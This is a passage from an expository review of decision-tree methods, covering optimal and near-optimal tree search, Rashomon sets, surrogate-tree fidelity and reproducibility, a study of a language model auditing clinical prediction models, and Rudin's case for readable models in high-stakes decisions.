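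They changed Bertsimas and Dunn's program to maximize leaf accuracy, with a depth of at most four and at least 50 training records per leaf. On a data set called pol, their tree and a CART tree had similar overall accuracy, but the worst leaf correctly classified 57.1% of the new records that reached it in the CART tree and 86.5% in theirs. Across 23 data sets, the worst leaf was on average about seven percentage points more accurate in their trees than in CART's. After eight hours on each training set, the solver still left an average gap of about 60% between the best tree it had found and its bound on the best possible one, so their trees may be far from optimal.

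The improvement reduces overall accuracy. On the COMPAS data, which concern whether defendants reoffend within two years, their tree was less than 65% accurate, compared with almost 67% for CART. It also still had weak rules. One rule, which predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offenses will reoffend, was right for only 60% of new cases.

To recover the lost accuracy, Nemecek and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost ensemble in each leaf. The combined model was only about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary XGBoost model. But the tree alone agreed with the combined model on just 62.3% of records on average, so its rules give a different answer from the combined model on more than a third of records.

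Maximizing the purity of the worst leaf can also hide the groups that most need attention. In the loan tree with four leaves, the worst leaf has a purity of 60%. Removing the split on job tenure raises the minimum to 67%, because it merges the mixed group of new employees with a much larger group that mostly repays. Removing every split raises it to 70%, but leaves a single rule that predicts repayment for everyone. Leaf accuracy is therefore more useful as a check on a tree that already separates the classes well, or alongside a limit on total errors, than as the only objective.

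### Searching carefully only near the root

Programs that search for the optimal tree spend most of their time on the lower levels, where the number of possible trees is largest. Babbar and colleagues found that this effort gains little. In large collections of near-optimal trees, a greedy algorithm would usually have chosen the same splits near the leaves, but less often near the root.

Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only down to a lookahead depth. For a tree of depth five with a lookahead of two, it works as follows:

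1. Consider the possible combinations of splits for the top two levels, using stored answers and bounds to skip as many as possible.
2. For each combination, complete the lower three levels greedily and calculate the cost of the whole tree.
3. Keep the top two levels that give the lowest cost.
4. Replace each greedy subtree below them with the optimal subtree for its records.

Exclusive-or shows why even a short lookahead helps. If the program tries feature A at the root, a greedy algorithm will then choose B in both branches, because B now separates the classes perfectly. The completed tree makes no errors, which shows that A is a good first split. Babbar and colleagues prove that on some data SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy tree is barely better than guessing. They also prove that SPLIT never has a higher loss on the training records than a greedy tree that uses entropy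 under the same limits. Earlier lookahead methods had no such guarantee and sometimes produced worse trees than greedy growth.

In theory, the time saved at depth five grows with the square of the number of features. In experiments, SPLIT was often over 100 times faster than existing optimal programs, and its trees had similar accuracy and numbers of leaves. On a data set of bicycle rentals in Washington, it took about ten seconds, while GOSDT, an optimal program based on dynamic programming, took about 1,000. A variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead only one split at a time. It chooses the root by completing each candidate tree greedily, then repeats the process in each branch. It usually took about one second on the same data. For very small trees, SPLIT could be slightly slower than the optimal program, which was already fast.

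SPLIT does not prove that its tree is the best one. This matters little to someone who wants a short set of rules, because such a proof would cover only the training records and the listed thresholds.

### Tree size and richer splits in 2026

Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), in *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, tested TREVIS, their program for finding small trees, against greedy and optimal methods on 18 data sets. TREVIS uses ordinary single-threshold splits. It first trains a neural network on 20,000 random trees to represent each tree as a point in a 60-dimensional space. A second network learns to predict a tree's score from its point. TREVIS then moves many points toward higher predicted scores, turns the best 500 back into trees, and keeps the one that scores best on the actual records.

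The scores below are F1 on new records, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. All five methods had a maximum depth of five and used the same yes-or-no features.

| Method | Search | Average F1 | Average leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | greedy | 0.832 | 11.9 |
| FLOW | integer program | 0.791 | 10.1 |
| GOSDT | dynamic programming with a price per leaf | 0.841 | 11.1 |
| DL8.5 | dynamic programming without a price per leaf | 0.851 | 19.4 |
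| TREVIS | neural network | 0.841 | 8.9 |

DL8.5 had the best average score but the largest trees, more than twice the size of TREVIS's. FLOW ran out of time on 17 of the 18 data sets, which shows that integer programs still scale poorly. TREVIS matched GOSDT with about two fewer leaves, but not necessarily because it searches better. GOSDT already looks for the lowest total of errors and leaf penalties, so the difference may come from TREVIS optimizing F1 instead of errors, or from how each method chose its leaf penalty. These gains are small next to the differences in running time. CART took about a hundredth of a second per data set on average, TREVIS about eight minutes and GOSDT about 16.

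Another way to get a smaller tree is to allow several cut points on the same feature in one split. *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026) searches for optimal trees of this kind. If default is common among borrowers under 25 and over 70, an ordinary tree needs two splits and three leaves to separate them from everyone else. Literati can use one split that sends both age groups to the same branch. It penalizes each split by λ and each cut point by α, so the total penalty is λ + 2α for the single split and 2λ + 2α for the two ordinary splits. Upadhya and Cohen report higher accuracy than existing tree methods on both training and new records across 24 data sets.

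Park and colleagues instead give each range of values its own branch. Their program adjusts all the splits together by gradient descent and removes unnecessary branches. Its trees had the best average accuracy on 21 data sets among single trees with the same depth limit, with the two classes weighted equally. But they had more leaves than the others. With three branches per split, a tree of depth four can have up to 81 leaves, compared with 16 for two-way splits.

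These results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different data sets, scores and measures of size. A tree with few splits may contain many cut points, and a tree with short paths may have too many rules to read as a whole. With Literati, a rule can include the condition "age is below 25 or above 70", so its region is no longer a single box. One such condition is probably easier to read than two rules with the same prediction, but a split with five or six cut points might not be. A fair comparison of these trees therefore requires the number of cut points as well as the number of leaves.

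### When many trees are almost equally good

An optimal tree minimizes the objective, but many other trees may score nearly as well. Researchers call the set of all models that score within a chosen margin of the best one a Rashomon set, after Breiman's term for cases in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

Suppose 190 is the lowest cost for a tree on the loan table. With a tolerance of 3%, any tree with a cost of up to 195.7 belongs to the set. A tree with three leaves and 164 errors would qualify, even if it used region where the best tree uses income. If the two trees disagree on 100 loans, the best tree is right on 52 of them and the other on 48. If the two were really equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three-quarters of the time. So we have no good reason, based on these data, to prefer one set of rules to the other.

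The number of near-optimal trees can be very large because subtrees combine. If each side of the root has 1,000 acceptable subtrees, there are up to a million ways to pair them. Arslan and colleagues note that with only ten features and a depth of four, the set can contain more than 10¹² trees. The set can also be small. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, a depth limit of five and a tolerance of one percentage point, RESPLIT, an extension of SPLIT, found 27 trees for the COMPAS data and 1,422 for the Spambase data, of which 850 were within the tolerance.

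Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the first 100 or 10,000. At each split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. The best tree with that split combines the first subtree on each list. The next candidates replace one of these with the second on its list, and the program takes the better candidate. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than an earlier program that had to find the whole set before sorting it.

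PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is faster still but may miss some trees. It starts with a limit on a tree's loss. For each possible split, it uses a version of LicketySPLIT to estimate the lowest loss of each side, and it drops the split if the two estimates add up to more than the limit. Otherwise it looks for all the subtrees that fit within the limit. On a data set with 5,000 records and 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took over 34 hours. Wherever Heile and colleagues could compare the result with the complete set, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average.

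It also showed that a poor approximation can be misleading. On two data sets, none of RESPLIT's trees belonged in the set, and PRAXIS found over a million trees that were better than RESPLIT's best. PRAXIS is also useful for finding a single tree. With a 3% tolerance, its best tree was optimal in every case that Heile and colleagues could check, on up to 50 versions of their data sets. In one of these cases, PRAXIS took less than three minutes and STreeD took more than 20 hours.

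A large set of trees doesn't always contain many different patterns, because some trees make the same splits in a different order and give identical predictions, like the two versions of the bank's loan policy in the previous section. To see how much the choice of tree matters, Arslan and colleagues measured each feature's importance by removing it and checking how much the objective value of the best trees rose. They did this with the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, and used the best 10,000 as the reference.

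| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same five most important features | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
| Similar ranking of all features | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

For the ranking, "similar" means that at least about 85% of pairs of features were in the same order. A single tree therefore often identifies the main features but rarely ranks them reliably. Even 100 trees gave a similar ranking for only 17 data sets. Results from the best 10,000 trees can also be wrong, because the trees come from the same records and can share sampling errors.

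A list of near-optimal trees can help people choose one that meets their other preferences. Arslan and colleagues compared ten million accurate trees by how equally they treated two groups of people, which showed how much less accurate a fairer tree would be. A bank could similarly look for a tree that doesn't use age, or one whose conditions its staff can check easily. It only has to check each tree on the list against these preferences, rather than build them into the search.

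Because other good trees exist, the bank can't conclude that its tree has revealed the pattern in the data, although this doesn't make the counts in a rule wrong. To support a claim about income, for example, the bank could check how many of the near-optimal trees use income, and how much worse the best tree without it would be. If that tree is hardly worse, other columns can replace income, and income appears in the rule partly because the search had to choose among them.

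## Why a tree that agrees with a model may not explain it, from 2018

Many different trees can fit a table, or another model's predictions, almost equally well. A surrogate tree with 95% fidelity to the bank's network may still be wrong about nearly every applicant of a certain kind, or test features that the network ignores. Fitting the surrogate again may also produce a different tree.

### Fidelity in each leaf

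Overall fidelity doesn't show whether a tree's disagreements with the network are concentrated in one group. Suppose the two disagree on 50 of 1,000 loans, so overall fidelity is 95%. All 50 could belong to a group of 60, such as self-employed applicants under 25. Fidelity would then be 100% for the other 940 loans but 17% for this group, which is worse than a coin toss.

An analyst can instead report fidelity for each leaf, estimated as the share of the leaf's training records for which the network predicts the leaf's class. This estimate is too high because the algorithm chose the leaf's boundaries to increase that share. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, fitted trees to neural networks on 25 data sets and found that these estimates were six percentage points too high on average. On a data set of sonar signals, the estimates averaged about 91%,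 while the actual fidelity was about 72%.

Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with records that they didn't use to train either the network or the tree. In its simplest form, the correction works as follows:

1. Among the held-out records that reach a leaf, count how often the network predicts the leaf's class.
2. For a new record in that leaf, calculate the share twice, once as if the network disagreed with the tree on the new record and once as if it agreed.
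3. Report the two shares as an interval.

If the network agrees on 18 of 20 held-out records, the interval runs from 18/21 to 19/21, or 86% to 90%. With 180 of 200, it runs from 89.6% to 90.0%. The full method, called Venn-Abers calibration, also merges leaves when their held-out shares are in a different order from the original estimates.

They applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in human metabolism. LogP measures how the molecule dissolves.

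| Conditions at the leaf | Prediction | Fidelity interval |
|---|---|---|
| LogP at most 1.2 | does not block the enzyme | 96% to 100% |
| LogP above 4.1 and four other conditions | blocks the enzyme | 93% to 99.5% |
| LogP above 2.5, and between 47% and 56% of carbon atoms of a certain type | undecided | 45% to 66% |

A chemist can describe the network with the top rule but not with the bottom one. The bottom rule's low fidelity means that its conditions don't determine what the network predicts, not that the network is wrong about those molecules.

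Across the 25 data sets, calibration reduced the average bias from six points to less than one. The intervals are correct on average over many records, but they are not confidence intervals for a single leaf. For a count of 18 out of 20 records, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, and an analyst making a claim about one leaf should use that wider range.

Johansson and colleagues set aside a third of the training records for calibration, which lowered the networks' average accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%. A bank with a finished network can avoid this drop in accuracy by calibrating on new applications. It doesn't have to wait to see who repays, because calibration needs only the network's predictions.

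A leaf's fidelity is still an average. If the group of 60 lies inside a leaf with 300 loans, the leaf's fidelity is 83%. To find the group, the analyst can search for regions where the tree and the model often disagree, the way auditors search for a model's errors.

### Agreement through the wrong feature

Suppose the bank's network refuses exactly those applicants who have missed a payment. It also receives a column recording whether a debt collector has contacted the applicant, but ignores it. This column matches the missed-payment column for 970 of 1,000 applicants. An analyst who leaves out missed payments and fits a tree to the other columns can get 97% fidelity with a single split on debt-collector contact, which has no effect on the network's decisions.

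An analyst who can run the network on altered records can find the mistake by changing each column separately. Adding more records of the same kind would not reveal it.

| Change to all 1,000 records | Network predictions that change | Tree predictions that change | Fidelity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| reverse "contacted by a debt collector" | 0 | 1,000 | 3% |
| reverse "missed a payment" | 1,000 | 0 | 3% |

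The test can fail in two ways. Some altered records may be impossible, such as an applicant who has never borrowed but has missed a payment, and the network's behavior on them may not matter. Also, if the network refuses applicants when either column is "yes", changing one column at a time has no effect on applicants with "yes" in both, so the analyst also has to try changing both columns together.

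*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes this problem in criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features are correlated with race, a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest if the defendant is black. Rudin argues that the news organization ProPublica made this kind of error with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the effect of race might appear only because the linear model fits the other features poorly.

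Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This is sensible, and the summaries still matter. A summary can show that a score rates black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, which is a fact about the score's effects whether or not race is an input. But it can't show what the score would be if only a defendant's race were different.

A surrogate can also make the opposite error and leave out a feature that the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) show in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with high fidelity can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model.

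### Interventions inside a network

Researchers with access to a network's internal parts can alter those too. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* describes such tests on three tabular foundation models. The study's simple rules, which were votes and averages rather than trees, had to match each network's accuracy and individual predictions, and their probabilities had to have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's. Each rule also had to still hold after an intervention that kept only the parts of the network named in the rule.

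The rule for the network TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. One of the network's later layers gives each labelled row a weight, and the rule adds up the weights for each class. When the researchers made all the weights equal, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common class. The rule met all the requirements on 40 of 49 data sets. It worked best with two classes, where the correlation averaged 0.93, and worst with ten, where it averaged 0.80.

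For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representation of the rows in each class and assigns a new record to the class with the nearest average. This rule passed on 43 data sets. For the third network, Mitra, the best rule was again a vote, but it was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, which exceeded the three-point limit.

The three networks have almost the same average accuracy, between 85% and 86%, even though they need different rules. Using class averages with TabPFNv2 lowers accuracy by 33 points, and using the vote with TabICLv2 lowers it by 40. The rules can also be used to predict how each network can fail. For example, reversing the labels of the rows with the most weight damages TabPFNv2's predictions.

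Even so, the researchers call the rules simple, falsifiable descriptions of each network's behavior and don't present them as accounts of its internal computation. Surrogate trees rarely undergo such demanding tests, and a tree with 97% fidelity on ordinary records could fail them badly, as the debt-collector example shows.

### Whether the same tree would come back

When two splits are almost equally good, a second run with newly generated records may choose the other one, and everything below it can change too. The 2018 test by Zhou and colleagues, which keeps generating records until this is unlikely, works as follows:

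1. Generate n records that reach the node, label them with the model, and calculate the weighted Gini impurity of each candidate split.
2. For each rival to the best split, estimate the probability that it would beat the best split on a new sample of the same size.
3. Add up these probabilities. The total is an upper limit on the chance that a new sample would lead to a different split.
4. If the total is above a chosen limit, such as 10%, generate more records and repeat the test. Otherwise, make the split.

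Step 2 uses the gap d between the two splits' impurities. In large samples this gap approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ depends on the model and the two splits. The old and new samples both vary, so the gap in the new sample differs from the observed one with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To keep the risk from one rival below 5%, the analyst therefore needs about

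n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/d²

records. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.002. With 1,000 records, the rival has a 33% chance of winning next time, and it takes about 13,500 records to reduce this to 5%. If the gap were 0.0002, it would take about 1.35 million.

Zhou and colleagues fitted trees with at most five levels of splits to a random forest for each of eight data sets, allowing up to 500,000 records per split. They repeated the process 100 times with the forest unchanged. For comparison, they fitted trees to a single fixed sample nine times the size of the training data.

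| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, with the test | Runs that gave the most common tree, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart rate | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
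| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With the fixed sample, almost every run gave a different tree, although the trees agreed with the forest about as often as those grown with the test. Fidelity therefore could not be used to detect that the rules would change from run to run.

The depression data came from 836 people who had answered 88 questions and received a clinical diagnosis. With the most common tree, a person answers at most five questions, and the result agrees with the forest's about 90% of the time. A psychiatrist could use this tree for a quick first screening. The tree would then make the prediction, so the rule along its path would be the real reason for the result, even if chance partly determined the tree's shape. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the tree has to be reproducible if people want to learn about the forest from it.

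They also fitted a tree to a forest that predicted reoffending from ProPublica's data on 7,214 defendants. This tree describes their own forest, not the COMPAS score, and they don't report how often repeated runs produced the same tree. Fourteen of the 15 splits in their detailed table test age, sex or the number of prior offenses. The remaining split tests whether a defendant is African American, within a group of 918. The forest received race as an input, but the split alone doesn't prove that race affects the forest's predictions for that group, because other features are correlated with race.

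Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole trees instead of individual splits, so their test also works for other surrogates. They generate many candidate trees and treat two as the same if they test the same features in the same positions, even with different thresholds. They then increase the sample, up to 100,000 records, until they would probably choose the same group of trees again. In 100 runs on mammography data with trees of depth three, the most common structure appeared 44 times with samples of 1,000 records and 100 times when the test set the sample size. On breast cancer data, the count rose from 11 to 94. In their comparison, the 2018 test did not produce a stable tree on the breast cancer data.

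Without the larger samples, at least 64 of the mammography trees tested first for an irregular shape, and at least 27 tested first for a well-defined margin. Someone who assumed that the root tested the most important feature would have drawn different conclusions about the same forest from different runs.

Both methods can identify the better of two nearly tied splits by generating enough records, but that split is still only slightly better than the other. If two splits differ by 0.0002 in impurity, reporting that either would do is more informative than presenting one as the forest's logic.

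The tests also keep the model fixed. A forest trained on another sample of patients might lead to a different tree, even if the analyst generated many more records. The 2018 study does not resolve this. An analyst who can retrain the forest could check by training it on several random samples of the original data and fitting a tree to each version.

### How the choice of records changes the tree

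Even with unlimited records, different populations can give different trees. Suppose a network refuses applicants under 25 if their income is low, and everyone else if their debt is high. In each age group, half the applicants have a low income and half, independently, have high debt. If the surrogate has only one split, the best split depends on the share of applicants under 25.

| Records used to fit the tree | Fidelity with a split on debt | Fidelity with a split on income |
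|---|---|---|
| 10% under 25 | 95% | 55% |
| 50% under 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 90% under 25 | 55% | 95% |

A bank with mostly older customers would conclude that the network uses debt, while a bank that lends to students would conclude that it uses income. If half the applicants are under 25, the two splits tie and the choice between them is random. A tree with three splits could test age first and match the network in all three populations.

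Analysts should therefore say which population their records represent and measure fidelity again on any other population that matters. In the top row of the table, fidelity is only 50% for applicants under 25, who have little effect on the overall figure.

Measuring fidelity again still does not show whether a surrogate predicts real outcomes well. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for medical costs, for example, had high fidelity but lost the network's advantage in accuracy. In another test with linear surrogates, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then measured its performance on lower and higher incomes too. Fidelity is R² against the network's output, and lower error is better.

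| Income group | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and highest groups. But it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the highest. The network's training data had no incomes as high as those in the highest group, and its predictions became much less accurate there.

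### Local trees and deeper networks

Having a small tree explain only a single prediction can make it more faithful. LIME, a widely used method, generates variations of one record, gives more weight to those closest to it, and fits a simple model to the network's output for them. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate on eight data sets, using a network with four hidden layers, and measured fidelity as R² on the generated records.

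| Data set | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

On average, the ordinary trees accounted for only 60% of the variation in the network's output, even near a single record. For the diabetes and Ames housing data, a linear model did much better than a tree, perhaps because a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope.

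Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then varied the number of hidden layers. The fidelity of ordinary trees leveled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers, and that of linear models often dropped below 0.2 with three or more. They attribute this to the smooth, curved boundaries of deeper networks, which single-feature splits can follow only in steps.

The neural tree, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own method, replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, so a record can go partly down both branches. This usually raises fidelity, but each record no longer has a single path rule, and they did not test whether people could follow the resulting model.

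The ordinary trees were almost perfectly stable. When the researchers repeated the process for the same record, the feature importance scores had an average similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical proportions. On the wine data, stability was 0.997 but fidelity was 0.40, so an explanation can be stable and still describe the network poorly.

### Whether faithful surrogates expose planted flaws

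A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps people find faults in the model. Bastani and colleagues had found that their small trees could expose a feature that gave away the outcome. In November 2026, Liu and Yang reported a larger test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using formulas instead of trees as surrogates for models that predicted death or disability after a stroke.

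They trained eight models on 25 clinical variables from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They then made three flawed copies of each model, with one flaw per copy:

- The model's risk estimate was too low for a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, which covered 6% to 13% of patients.
- The effect of a known risk factor, such as age, was reversed.
- The estimated risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

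OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get the audited model's predictions for any patient it described, but it had no access to the model's internals and wasn't told which models had flaws. In each audit, it had to write a formula that imitated the model and list the model's problems.

The language model's formulas matched the models' output very closely, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. But the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, many of them products of two features, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read such a formula at a glance.

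The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program, written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw, found all 24. The language model's instructions also named the kinds of problem to report, so its success doesn't show that it would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

The result also doesn't show that the faithful formulas exposed the flaws. Liu and Yang judged detection from the list of problems, which the language model could compile by querying the clinical model directly. High fidelity alone would be weak evidence that a formula had captured a flaw, because missing one may barely lower R². The models output log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome. A flaw that lowers this output by one unit for 10% of patients adds a variance of 0.09. If a model's output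 had a variance of 2, the R² of a formula that ignored the flaw completely would fall by only about 0.045.

The list of problems also contained many false alarms. Of 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a predefined check. In a later analysis, most of the failed reports turned out to describe real but small effects, and Liu and Yang could find no basis in the model for 15% of all the checkable reports. The language model reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. When a model did have a planted flaw, however, the language model nearly always listed it first.

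An accurate description of a model can also be an unreliable description of patients. The audits produced 601 unexpected relationships from the eight clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk more than expected. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. Of those that also held in the training data, 33% held among later patients, but a simple statistical search of the same data did about as well, at 30%.

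### Rudin's case for a readable model

Rudin proposes building readable models instead of using surrogates to justify high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. The exact trees of Vidal and colleagues fit this argument, since the small ones can replace their forests and the large ones are too big to read as a whole.

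An opaque model with a surrogate also gives people two models to check instead of one. The opaque model is hard to combine with information it lacks. For example, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. COMPAS also uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their record.

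The argument depends heavily on the claim that readable models are usually as accurate as black-box ones when the columns of a table have clear meanings. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%, and Rudin's team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

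The COMPAS comparison is weaker than it looks. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its formula is secret. Three rules that match COMPAS might not match a large model trained on the same data.

Rudin acknowledges that readable models can require more computation and knowledge of the subject, and that many organizations have nobody trained to build them. Companies also have little reason to offer a model that customers could copy onto a card. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

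The most direct reply to Rudin is that the opaque model may be more accurate. In Johansson and colleagues' enzyme study, the network was right for 76.4% of molecules and the surrogate tree for 71.8%, a difference of about 580 molecules out of 12,665. Across their 25 data sets, the networks averaged 80.6% accuracy and the trees 77.9%. These figures don't refute Rudin, because the researchers fitted the trees to imitate networks and did not look for the best readable model. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, slightly higher than the neural networks and the boosted trees, so an opaque model would have gained nothing there. The size of the advantage depends on the data set, which is a good reason to adopt Rudin's milder proposal and measure it each time.

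Another reply is that the model may already be in use. A bank can replace its network with a small tree, but the new tree won't explain why the network refused someone last year. The applicant, or a regulator, needs to know how the old model behaved. Even then, running the old network on altered versions of the application, if possible, is a better way to explain one refusal than relying on the surrogate's path rule.

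Finally, the people who need an explanation may be unable to replace the model. Liu and Yang note that commercial clinical models are often available only through an interface that returns predictions. A hospital using such an interface can't inspect the model's internals or retrain it, and Rudin's proposals would help only if lawmakers adopted them. But the hospital can use a surrogate tree to decide what to test. For each rule that matters, it can generate new records in the leaf's region, compare the tree's predictions with the model's, and then change each feature in the rule separately. These checks don't require patient outcomes, so the hospital can do them before using the model on anyone.
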